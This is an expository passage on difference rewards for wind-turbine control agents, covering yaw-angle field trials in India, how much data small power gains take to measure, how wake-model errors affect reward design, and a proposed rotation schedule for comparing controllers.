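An operator can estimate an *average* difference reward by changing one turbine at a time, even though an hour of real wind can't be replayed. The first experiment in India made this kind of estimate, though not under that name. From February to April 2020, the front turbine held angles between −25 and 25 degrees for an hour each while the other two operated normally. In a northerly wind, turning the front turbine 20 degrees one way raised the three turbines' combined power by 28.6%, and turning it 20 degrees the other way lowered the total by 5.1%. If the default action is to face the wind, these changes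 are the front turbine's average difference rewards for the two actions, as percentages of normal output.

Effects that large are easy to detect, but most are much smaller when averaged over all wind conditions. The main Indian experiment took about four months to measure a gain of 0.4% to within 0.3 percentage points. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as much data, so agents learning such small effects from scratch on real turbines would need years.

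Field trials can also reveal errors in the model behind a reward. In the Indian trial, the wake model's predictions fell within the measurements' confidence intervals for 46 of 64 combinations of wind direction and angle, and the model generally underestimated the gains. A talk from the industry association's technology workshop, listed in WindEurope's *Presentations* (2026), warns that estimates can differ materially between wake models, or between settings of the same model. A difference reward calculated from such a model is aligned with the team score the model predicts, which may rank two angles differently from the real farm's score.

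The switching schedules from the wind trials could be used to compare rewards directly. An operator could train controllers on L, G and D in a simulator, with the same weights on energy and load, then rotate them on the same turbines every hour or so. Measuring energy and wear separately would reveal any waste, and repeating the trial with different weights would show whether the balance between the two shifted as intended.
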